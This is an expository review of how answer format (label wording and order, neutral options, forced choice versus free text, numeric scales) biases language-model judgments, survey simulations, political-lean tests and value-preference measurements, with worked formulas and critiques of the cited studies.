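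The last row of the table looks like an exception because the prompt in that condition asked whether the headline was negative, so "No" counted as positive. The models called 40.7% of headlines negative when asked about negative sentiment and 23.2% positive when asked about positive sentiment, which leaves about 36% that were apparently neither. Many headlines were probably neutral and the models answered "No" to both questions, which made "No" a neutral answer in a format that was supposed to exclude one.

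This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also leaned negative with the meaningless labels "K" and "L". The models may have put neutral headlines in the negative category. Lu and colleagues infer separate tendencies towards negative judgments and towards the word "No". They point out that people, by contrast, usually say "yes" more often when they have only two options.

### Label order and wording

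A model may answer "no" because of a bias toward the word itself, its position among the listed answers, or the verdict it expresses. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten aligned Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate prompt, whether it opposed it. Huang also varied which answer came first, and repeated the test with labels such as "A" and "B" in place of "yes" and "no". The resulting scale runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no" however the question is put, to 1, for a model that always answers "yes".

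With "yes" listed first and no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, where a negative score means a lean towards "no". The word "no" itself accounted for −0.70 and its place in the list for −0.21. Allowing the model to reason brought the score 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", so the lean towards "no" in the older models Lu and colleagues tested is not a general trait of language models.

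GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased in this test, with a score of −0.08. But when the labels were "A" and "B", it scored 0.42, favouring whichever label affirmed the question. It tended to say it approved when asked about approval and opposed when asked about opposition, a bias that swapping the order of "yes" and "no" would not have revealed.

Such biases matter most for items on which the model is undecided. Huang describes the probability that a model endorses a course of action as:

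P(endorses) = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's own view, which Huang estimated from ratings and which runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The strength of the label bias is m, with a plus sign when the bias favours endorsement and a minus sign when it opposes it. The value of s is small if the model switches abruptly from rejecting to endorsing as θ rises. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is evenly split on a dilemma (θ = 0), it endorses the action 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. If it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. A test made up of dilemmas on which the model has a strong view would therefore miss most of the bias.

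In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports a similar problem in classification tasks. He tested about a dozen aligned models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ambiguous items. An item's label changed nearly every time he altered the prompt template or the order of the categories, and in some models it changed every time. He doesn't report a comparison with repeated runs of an identical prompt, so random variation may explain part of this.

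Padolsey also found that the same text received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E. The symbols may not be the only cause, because the letter scale started with the most severe rating (A stood for high sexism), whereas a numerical scale normally ends with it.

The order of worked examples in a prompt can matter even more. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) asked small models to label movie reviews after seeing a few labelled ones. In some tests they replaced "positive" and "negative" with unrelated words, such as "cat" and "dog". One chat-tuned model answered "cat" for 82–100% of reviews when the examples alternated between the two labels, but for at most 17% when the same examples were reordered to put all the "cat" ones first. The arbitrary labels make this an extreme test.

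Letting a model answer in its own words avoids biases towards particular labels. Huang asked the models to state what they would do in each dilemma, then had judges from two model families classify the answers. One of these families came from the same company as several of the tested models. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never assigned an answer to opposite sides. The stated decisions also correlated with the views Huang had estimated from ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. These aligned models rarely gave noncommittal answers in free text, although the prompt did ask for a decision. A later section covers prompts that offer "equal" or "depends" as an answer.

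### Label use in base and aligned models

Lu and colleagues left the comparison of base and aligned models to future work. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) have since compared how base and aligned versions of ordinary language models use labels, but they did not test whether alignment training makes models choose a neutral label more often.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of two sizes. Each label was the correct answer equally often, so an unbiased model should use the labels about equally. For yes-or-no questions, they measured bias as the distance between 50% and the share of "yes" answers. A bias of 0.41 means the model gave the same answer 91% of the time.

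The instruction-tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly. Llama 3.1 8B was less biased on all ten datasets after instruction tuning. The table shows the four datasets with yes-or-no questions, including accuracy before and after a correction for label bias.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Bias: base, tuned | Accuracy: base, tuned | Corrected accuracy: base, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.203, 0.159 | 74.2%, 78.8% | 86.6%, 84.6% |
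| Reading comprehension | 0.410, 0.131 | 59.0%, 86.6% | 87.9%, 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 0.185, 0.036 | 79.0%, 86.3% | 87.0%, 86.3% |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.305, 0.122 | 65.9%, 75.0% | 72.5%, 75.5% |

To make the correction, Bhatt and Ivanova took 100 questions with known answers and calculated the average log-probability that the model gave to each label. They subtracted each label's average from its log-probability on each remaining question. This moves the cutoff between "yes" and "no" without adding information about any particular question.

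After the correction, the base model was nearly as accurate as the tuned one, and slightly more accurate on two of the datasets. On these questions, then, instruction tuning mostly improved where the model put its cutoff and hardly changed how well it distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones. Tuning also made the answers less concentrated on one label, whereas the aligned models in the previous section usually concentrated their scores more.

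Two of the datasets did include a neutral label. In these, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, with the answers coded as 0, 1 and 2. Models strongly overused 1. Bhatt and Ivanova list 1 as the code for "implies", but these datasets usually use it for "neutral", so it is unclear whether the models favored a definite answer or the neutral one. In either case, alignment training did not create the preference for 1, since it was strongest in a base model, Gemma 3 27B.

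### A "neutral" label that the prompt did not offer

Guo and Yuan found that a neutral answer appeared only after tuning in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write one word after another, but a diffusion model starts with blank positions and fills them in over several steps. Guo and Yuan compared the base model with a version its developers had tuned on example conversations. The prompts contained sentences whose labels alternated between two options, followed by a new sentence for the model to label.

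With three to eight examples in the prompt, the chat-tuned version answered "neutral" for 9–19% of the 200 test sentences, although no example used that word. "Neutral" made up 91–97% of its answers outside the two labels. These answers became rarer as the number of examples grew and disappeared by 24 examples. With no examples, the model gave other unrequested answers, such as numbers and star ratings, but never "neutral".

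Guo and Yuan report that the base version of LLaDA always answered with one of the two labels. This can only be true of prompts that contained examples. When prompts contained no examples, at least 98% of answers matched neither label in 47 of 50 combinations of model and label pair, and those 47 must include most of the combinations for this model.

The tuned model may have learned from training examples that "neutral" is a common label, without becoming any more cautious. Sentiment classifiers often have "neutral" as a third category alongside "positive" and "negative". Guo and Yuan don't name the label pair in this analysis, but with two examples some of the stray answers were cut-off spellings of "negative", which suggests that the pair was "positive" and "negative".

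The model also judged the reviews poorly. With eight examples, it labelled 90% of the reviews "positive", although half were negative, and its accuracy was about what guessing would give. If most of the remaining 10% were labelled "neutral", the model hardly ever answered "negative". A model that had learned to be careful would probably use "neutral" mainly for mixed or unclear reviews, and there is no sign that this one did.

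Guo and Yuan acknowledge that all their conclusions about tuning rest on one pair of related models. One pair can show that tuning sometimes introduces a neutral answer, but not that it usually does. The pair also provides no evidence about preference tuning, the supposed cause in the cautious-answer hypothesis, because the chat model was tuned only on example conversations.

Base models sometimes give answers that aren't among the offered labels too. When it had few examples, the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, which writes one word after another, gave an answer other than "right" or "left", such as "middle", in 45–74% of cases. In a test that required one of four labels for news articles, both the base and the tuned version of Dream, another diffusion model, used none of the four when the prompt contained 12 or more examples.

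In the same news test, tuning had a different effect from the one Bhatt and Ivanova found. With labels that described the topics, such as "sports" and "business", the tuned version of LLaDA gave the same label to at least 70% of articles in 26 of 45 conditions, compared with 11 of 45 for the base version. Tuning made Llama use the labels more evenly but LLaDA less evenly, so its effect on labels, like its effect on scores, depends on the model and the task.

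## Survey and political questions answered by number, free text or forced choice

Survey questions about tastes and opinions have no correct answers, so researchers can only compare a model's answers with people's. Companies and social scientists increasingly use language models in place of survey respondents, and others give models political questionnaires to see which way they lean. The results depend heavily on whether the model must give a number, choose a listed option or write freely.

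### Would you buy this product?

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about proposed personal care products, answered by 9,300 people in the United States. Each person saw one product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both aligned models, to play each person. The prompt gave the person's age, gender and other known details, and showed the same product.

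When the models had to answer with a number, they mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most people had answered 4 or 5. The models' answers show central tendency in the strict sense of clustering at the middle of the scale, unlike the scores near 8 that aligned models favour when they rate quality.

Maier and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers matched the human ones by comparing cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers at or below each rating:

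similarity = 1 − largest gap between the two cumulative shares

Suppose 5% of people answer 1, 5% answer 2, 15% answer 3, 35% answer 4 and 40% answer 5. Their average is 4.0, the same as the average across the real surveys. If a model always answers 3, the largest gap is at 3, where the model's cumulative share is 100% and the human share is 25%. The similarity is then 0.25, almost the same as GPT-4o's actual result of 0.26.

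In two other conditions, the models first wrote a short statement about whether they would buy the product. In one condition, the same model then converted the statement to a number in a separate prompt, and in the other, the researchers mapped it to the scale by text similarity. The table shows how similar the models' answers were to people's, and then how well the models ranked the products. A ranking score of 100% means that a model's average ratings correlate with people's as strongly as two random halves of the human panel correlate with each other.

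| Format | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.26; 82% | 0.39; 80% |
| Statement, rated by the model | 0.72; 85% | 0.59; 92% |
| Statement, mapped by text similarity | 0.88; 90% | 0.80; 91% |

The numerical answers ranked the products fairly well despite bunching at 3, because the occasional 2s and 4s went to the right products. When GPT-4o saw only a text description of each product instead of the full slide, plain numbers gave the best ranking, at 90% compared with 83% for text similarity. Asking for a number may be good enough for a company that only wants to know which product is most popular, but the numbers are badly misleading about how many people would buy it.

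### Mapping a statement to the scale

The mapping uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. Maier and colleagues wrote a reference statement for each rating, along the lines of "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" for 1 and "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for 5. They computed the cosine similarity between the model's statement and each reference statement, subtracted the lowest of the five values from all of them, and divided each result by the total. With invented similarities for a statement such as "I'd probably buy it", the calculation looks like this:

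| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| After subtracting the lowest | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Share of the answer | 0% | 9% | 17% | 43% | 31% |

The subtraction is necessary because statements about buying a product are all similar, even when they express opposite intentions. Without it, the shares in this example would all lie between 18% and 23%. The researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results. Adding up the shares for all simulated respondents gives the distribution for the survey.

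### Does the mapping create the spread?

One objection to this method is that it spreads answers out whatever the model writes, because it counts a single statement as partly a 2, partly a 3, partly a 4 and partly a 5. If every simulated respondent wrote the statement in the example, the result would have a similarity of 0.91 to the invented human panel above, even though their answers were identical.

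Something similar happened when Maier and colleagues left out the personal details. Gemini's similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its ranking measure fell from 91% to 16%, or to 50% with the best single set of reference statements. The answers looked more like those of a human panel but contained much less information about the products. A conventional statistical model given only the respondents' details and each product's category, price tier and origin reached a similarity of 0.80, so a high similarity is not very hard to reach.

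The condition in which the model rated its own statements is a useful control because it gives each statement one whole number rather than spreading it over several. GPT-4o's similarity was still 0.72, so about three quarters of its improvement over plain numbers did not depend on the mapping. For Gemini, about half of the improvement did not depend on it.

In the control, the prompt for rating the statements included examples of which statements deserve which rating, but the models that answered directly with a number had no such examples. Without the examples, the ratings were as narrow as the direct numbers, so part of the gain may come from the examples instead of from free text. The narrow ratings also suggest that the models had trouble placing an opinion on the scale, even when it was already written out. Encouraging the models to use the upper end of the scale raised the similarity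 a little but made the product rankings worse.

The 0.88 is probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. They also tried the method on a second question, about how relevant the product was, with new reference statements. Gemini's similarity was 0.81 with the mapping and 0.62 when it rated its own statements, but its own ratings ranked the products better. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Seven of the nine work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive, which could save money by replacing some of its human panels with models. The researchers do not name the company that supplied the surveys.

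### Midpoint answers in newer models

The tendency of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer 3 is not universal among newer models. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, asking for a whole number each time. Of the ten models they list (one at two reasoning settings), they name only Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as tending to answer at the midpoint.

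These two models had the highest and lowest refusal rates of the ten, at 20.8% and 0.8%, so midpoint answers are not simply a substitute for outright refusal. The two also agreed best with the human respondents, partly because the measure scores each answer by its distance from the person's, which favours midpoints. Wightman and colleagues recognised this problem and calculated what a model that always chose the midpoint would score.

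### Removing the middle option

All these models are aligned, so the results cannot show whether alignment training caused the midpoint answers. An early experiment by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, included base models. It used 126 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center with four or five ordered answers, and compared each original with a version that removed the middle option or, if there was none, added one. For example, one version of a question asked whether the US military should be reduced or increased, "somewhat" or "a great deal", and the other also offered "kept about as is". Each model answered each version 50 times.

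When a survey question has no middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to move to the moderate answers on either side, so the researchers measured how much the share of moderate answers rose. The table compares Llama 2 base models with their chat versions, which had undergone instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also shows the effect of asking whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "allowed", and of reversing the order of the options. The units appear to be percentage points.

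| Llama 2 | Middle option: base, chat | "Forbid" wording: base, chat | Reversed order: base, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.1, 20.1 | −60.4, −7.1 | 24.9, −9.8 |
| 13B | −3.5, 21.3 | −55.1, −7.3 | 45.8, −9.3 |
| 70B | 12.2, 26.5 | −42.2, 4.0 | 5.1, −0.5 |

The middle option affected the chat models much more strongly. If removing it adds 20 points to the moderate answers, it had probably been chosen about that often, unless some answers also moved in from the extremes. Solar, an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, had an effect of 17.5, between the base and chat versions. This would fit the idea that both stages of alignment training contributed, although Solar and the chat model were trained on different data.

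The other columns suggest a less interesting explanation, that alignment training may have made the models more responsive to the options in general, with no special preference for the middle. A base model that usually answers "A" regardless of the question would appear to react strongly to the word "forbid", because "A" means permission in one version and prohibition in the other. It would also react strongly to a reversed order, as the two smaller base models did. But adding a middle option would hardly change its answers. The base model least affected by order, the 70B one, was also the only one with a clear positive effect of the middle option. This explanation agrees with Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that instruction-tuned models usually used labels more evenly.

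Two more problems make the result less certain. First, spelling mistakes affected the chat models more than the base models in 23 of 29 comparisons. In the 7B chat model, scrambling the letters inside words changed the share of moderate answers by 15.8 points, not far below the 20.1-point change for the middle option. Second, Tjuatja and colleagues define moderate answers as "B" and "D", which is correct for five options, but with four options "D" is an extreme answer. They do not say whether they adjusted for this.

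They also added a "don't know" option to the same questions. When people have this option, some of those without an opinion typically choose it instead of the middle answer, so the middle loses answers. In the three Llama chat models, the middle lost at most 1.6 points, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it gained 11.9. These models' tendency to choose the middle therefore did not work like a lack of opinion in people.

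### Balanced prose, partisan structure

Free text offers more ways to stay neutral than a middle option does. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics. Meta had trained the aligned version with example responses and DPO. The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The aligned model described the healthcare proposal neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

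This supports the cautious-answer hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because the base model was only continuing a text, and much of the political writing on the internet is partisan. The aligned model also gave balanced answers outside politics. When giving advice on the best way to cook a steak, it began by calling this "a matter of personal preference". It may have learned a general style for answering open questions, in which it normally starts by listing several views.

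Tam then looked for partisan differences inside the models. In earlier work, Tam had trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican one higher 93.5% of the time. Because the activations came from the aligned model, this result shows that alignment training had not removed the information that separates the parties.

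On the 84 prompts, the probe's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model and only from −0.01 to 0.39 for the aligned one. Tam also pushed the activations in partisan directions while the models wrote. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the aligned model still described them neutrally. But in the earlier work, pushing along the probe's whole partisan direction made the aligned model reverse its stance on some prompts. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model writes.

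The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The probe learned from the aligned model, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship at all, as Tam acknowledges, and the narrower range is hard to interpret. Most of the aligned model's scores were slightly Republican, mainly because of a constant offset due to the tweets and a formal style with numbered lists. Tam also points out that the pushes changed the probe's scores equally in both models, but this had to happen because the change depends only on the direction and size of the push. The remaining evidence is that a single model can still tell partisan texts apart and rarely writes one unprompted.

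### Do forced-choice political tests reveal a lean or create one?

Many researchers have reported that language models lean to the left. They usually rely on questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which asks respondents to rate their agreement with statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite a 2023 study that found ChatGPT to be pro-environmental and left-libertarian. They and Tam suspect that such results come largely from the format.

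Tam argues that a model asked whether the government should regulate corporations more has to pick an answer and cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Its picks may happen to match the ones the questionnaire counts as progressive, and the test cannot distinguish this from a real preference for liberal policies. Wachter and colleagues let models respond to 105 political statements in free text and had another model classify the responses. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.6% of its responses, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B did so in 55.0%. They also describe a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave substantively different answers in free text than when they had to choose one of the Political Compass's four options.

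A model that often avoids answering may still have a political lean. Wachter and colleagues found the remaining responses "balanced", but the comparison was with versions of the same models that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. A moderately left-leaning model would also fall between those two versions. Their study was a pilot, and both models it tested are now outdated.

By contrast, Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, argue that alignment training teaches models to hedge and that a forced choice avoids this. In their experiment, eight aligned models chose between pairs of films, and all of them preferred critically acclaimed films with little commercial success to blockbusters without critical acclaim. GPT-5.4 did so 87.8% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano 70.3%. The rankings were stable over five runs, which would be unlikely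 if the format produced arbitrary answers. But the rankings changed when the prompt asked for a film to recommend to a general audience, so the measured preference depends on the question. The main experiment included no free text, so it does not show that the same models would have hedged when writing freely.

A newer paper, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), also found a political lean under forced choice. It collected Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans took opposite sides. Before any further training, its model chose the liberal side on 82% of the political questions set aside for testing. This is unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't show that the model is to the left of the general public, which may also agree with very liberal Democrats on many of these questions.

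The two sides are partly measuring different things. A model takes the left-wing side in free text with this probability:

P(left) = P(takes a side) × P(left, given that it takes a side)

Suppose a model answering in free text takes a side on 10% of questions and chooses the left-wing side in 80% of those cases. Its answers are then left-wing 8% of the time, right-wing 2% of the time and neutral otherwise. On a forced-choice test, the same model might choose the left-wing answer 80% of the time, and both results would be correct.

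This reconciliation assumes that the model would split the same way on the questions it normally avoids. Forced answers alone cannot confirm this, for the reason *BayesJudge* gave about undeclared ties, and the results that Wachter and colleagues attribute to Röttger's team suggest that the assumption is sometimes false. A better test would compare forced answers with the positions the same model takes in free text, and check whether the forced answers survive changes in wording and option order. Huang's similar test on moral dilemmas found that the two formats mostly agreed, but this may not hold for political questions.

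The relevant measure depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a chatbot about gun control will usually get the balanced prose. A company that has a model sort thousands of posts into "reasonable" and "extreme" is using forced choice, so any lean in that format will affect the results, even if it never appears in conversation.

### Training towards one side

Alignment training can also move a model away from the middle. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained one copy of each model towards each side of six such contrasts. They call the starting models "base models", but at least GPT-4.1 mini was already aligned.

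After training on example answers, Llama chose the trained side on practically 100% of new questions. The effect was just as strong for questions about work and family, which the training had left out. It also appeared in free text, although the training contained none. Another model rated Llama's written answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced position and 7 as full support for the trained side. The average rose from 4.00 to 6.09. The starting average can't show whether the original model was neutral, because averaging over copies trained in opposite directions always gives 4.

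Preference tuning had a similar effect, and the mathematics explains why it has no built-in attraction to the middle. In theory, reinforcement learning with a reward model changes the probability of an answer y as follows:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y)

The number β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. Its probability rises to 62% with β = 5 and to 99% with β = 50. With a large β, a slight preference among raters for balanced answers therefore produces a model that is nearly always balanced, and a slight preference for one side produces a partisan model.

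In the experiment, the share of answers on the trained side was 52% at β = 5 and 92% at β = 1000. At β = 1000, the share was still 93% when a quarter of the simulated raters' preferences favoured the other side, and 70% when the preferences were split 55 to 45. These figures are less reliable than the ones for training on examples, because many of the models trained this way no longer assigned most of their probability to the two answer letters.

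The output format also affected how extreme the trained models appeared. Before training on examples, Llama could take either side when instructed on 88% of the multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it could do so on 0.9%, because it nearly always chose the trained side regardless of instructions. But when it wrote freely under the same instructions, it still argued for the opposite side, averaging 5.12 on a scale where 7 means full support for the requested side. After a short round of further training, in which it only had to identify which answer matched which view, it could again take either side when instructed on 95% of questions. Without instructions, it still chose the trained side 90% of the time.

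The training in this study was deliberately one-sided, and its multiple-choice questions offered no neutral answer that a model could have learned to prefer. Developers normally combine many objectives, some of which reward balance on political topics. The free-text results are therefore more informative here, since the models could have written balanced answers and mostly did not.

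## Value dilemmas with and without a neutral answer

Researchers also use forced choices to infer what a model values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of possible events from a set of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". All 23 were chat models, so they had gone through alignment training.

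### From forced choices to a scale of values

The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results over both orders. They then assumed that each event has a value (a utility) that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(sx² + sy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two events have means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the first event about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the means and standard deviations that best reproduced the observed choices. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The researchers concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

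Some of these values looked alarming. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is exp((b for Japan − b for the US) / a). An exchange rate of ten therefore requires a gap in b of 2.3 times a. Suppose all the standard deviations are 1. If a is 1, the gap is 2.3, and the model chooses the Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. If a is 0.1, meaning the model hardly responds to the number of lives, the gap is 0.23 and the model chooses the Japanese life 56% of the time. The same exchange rate can therefore reflect a strong preference between countries, or a slight one combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

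### What a forced answer cannot show

An even split between "A" and "B" is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model's giving the same letter in both orders indicates indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" whether the prompt listed $3,000 or a car first, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, and the averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

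The example shows that GPT-4o's answers respond to the amount of money. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent at $3,000, because a slight preference would produce the same answers if the position bias outweighed it. The better predictions don't show indifference either, because averaging removes position bias whether the bias signals indifference or is a meaningless habit.

Two more explanations for an even split come from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models forced choices that included dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. Because models often refuse to choose in such cases or say that they are picking at random, Chawla and colleagues assume that a share α of the answers are coin flips:

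P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) × P(x over y when the model really compares them)

*BayesJudge* proved that forced choices alone cannot show how often a judge finds two options equal. But if an undecided judge chooses at random with equal odds, results from many pairs give some indication, because a judge that is undecided half the time can pick any one option at most 75% of the time.

Alternatively, a model may switch between several orderings, each internally consistent. If it used two opposite orderings equally often, its answers would split evenly even though it was never indifferent. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the estimated number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

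### Equal lives or unequal lives

The exchange rates between countries may also depend on the lack of a neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as it had in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

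Khan and colleagues infer that the format largely produced the unequal values. This goes a little too far, because their test always had one life on each side, and "No preference" is the right answer there if all lives are worth the same. With ten American lives against one Japanese life, the same principle would require saving the ten, and "No preference" would be a sign that the model values the lives unequally. The result shows that GPT-4o endorses equality when the prompt offers it as an answer, but not how it would handle unequal numbers. Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright.

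### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of forced and neutral answers about values. It tests whether the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract (stated preferences) match the ones that guide their choices in concrete situations (revealed preferences). Chiu and colleagues had earlier compiled the 16 values, which include truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

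Each stated-preference question asked which of two conflicting values should generally take priority. The questions appeared in five wordings and both orders. In the version with neutral answers, a model could choose either value, say the two were equally important, or answer that it depended or that it could not decide.

The revealed preferences came from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues' AIRiskDilemmas collection. Each dilemma casts the model as an AI system that has to choose between two actions, and lists the values behind each action. For example, reporting a lie might stand for truthfulness, and letting it continue in order to save a life might stand for protection and care. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the other. These results were turned into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used for chess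 players. In the version with neutral answers, the model could also answer "equal" or "depends".

When neutral answers were available, they made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated preferences. The models differed more in the dilemmas, where the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, while variants of Mistral's 8B model gave a neutral answer nearly every time.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values by the remaining ones, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

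ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings, and n is 16. The results depended heavily on where the models could give a neutral answer:

| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Correlation across models | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely | About 0.2 |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Mostly higher | About 0.7 |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | Not given in the text |

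At a correlation of 0.2, a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places, barely less than the six and a half expected from unrelated rankings. At 0.7, they typically differ by fewer than four. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values would have a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time, so 0.2 is no evidence of agreement, but 0.7 is strong evidence.

In the second condition, more capable models also tended to have higher correlations. This finding is fragile because it comes from 16 models, was statistically significant with one measure of correlation (0.58) but not another (0.42), and did not appear in the other two conditions.

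### Why the correlation collapsed

The collapse occurs partly because neutral answers leave too few decisions to rank the values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them decides only 12. Connecting all 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15 comparisons, because each comparison can join at most two groups. Twelve comparisons leave at least four separate groups, and nothing determines how those groups rank against each other.

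But a shortage of stated preferences can't explain the difference between the second and third conditions, since both used the same stated rankings. The difference must come from the dilemmas. There are many more of these, so it takes a higher share of neutral answers to cause a shortage. If each action reflects two values, each value appears in about 750 dilemmas. About 75 of those remain usable if the model is neutral in 90% of them, and 7 or 8 if it is neutral in 99%, the level above which Mahajan and colleagues excluded models. The typical random error in a value's win rate grows from about 2 percentage points with no neutral answers to 6 at 90% and 18 at 99%. If the true win rates are spread between 40% and 60%, a correlation of 0.7 would fall to roughly 0.5 at 90% neutral answers and 0.2 at 99%.

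Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, and with so few values some of the results will fall below zero by chance. If chance doesn't explain the negative correlations, the remaining dilemmas are probably unrepresentative. For example, a model might choose an action only when the other one is plainly dangerous. Its ranking would then reflect its priorities in emergencies, which may differ from the general priorities it had stated.

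### Should neutral answers be dropped?

Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers because keeping them would create ties. Without them, however, a value can reach the top of the ranking on very little evidence. Each value appears in 150 questions about stated preferences, because it is compared with 15 other values in five wordings and two orders. Privacy could win 9 times, lose once and receive 140 neutral answers, yet rank above truthfulness, which wins 90 times and loses 60 times.

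| | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate, neutral dropped | Win rate, neutral as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 9 | 1 | 140 | 90% | 53% |
| Truthfulness | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Privacy ranks higher when neutral answers are dropped than when each counts as half a win. Counting them as half a win rarely produces exact ties over 150 questions, and Spearman's correlation can be calculated with the few that occur. If a model gives only neutral answers, all 16 values tie at 50%, which accurately describes that model but leaves no ranking to correlate.

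Counting "equal" as half a win for each value is reasonable, but counting "depends" the same way is not, because someone who says that the choice between privacy and protection depends on the situation may have a strong preference in every actual situation. The two answers should therefore be counted separately. A comparison model with a threshold, like Rao and Kupper's, could use "equal" as evidence that two values are close. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that future measurements should model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

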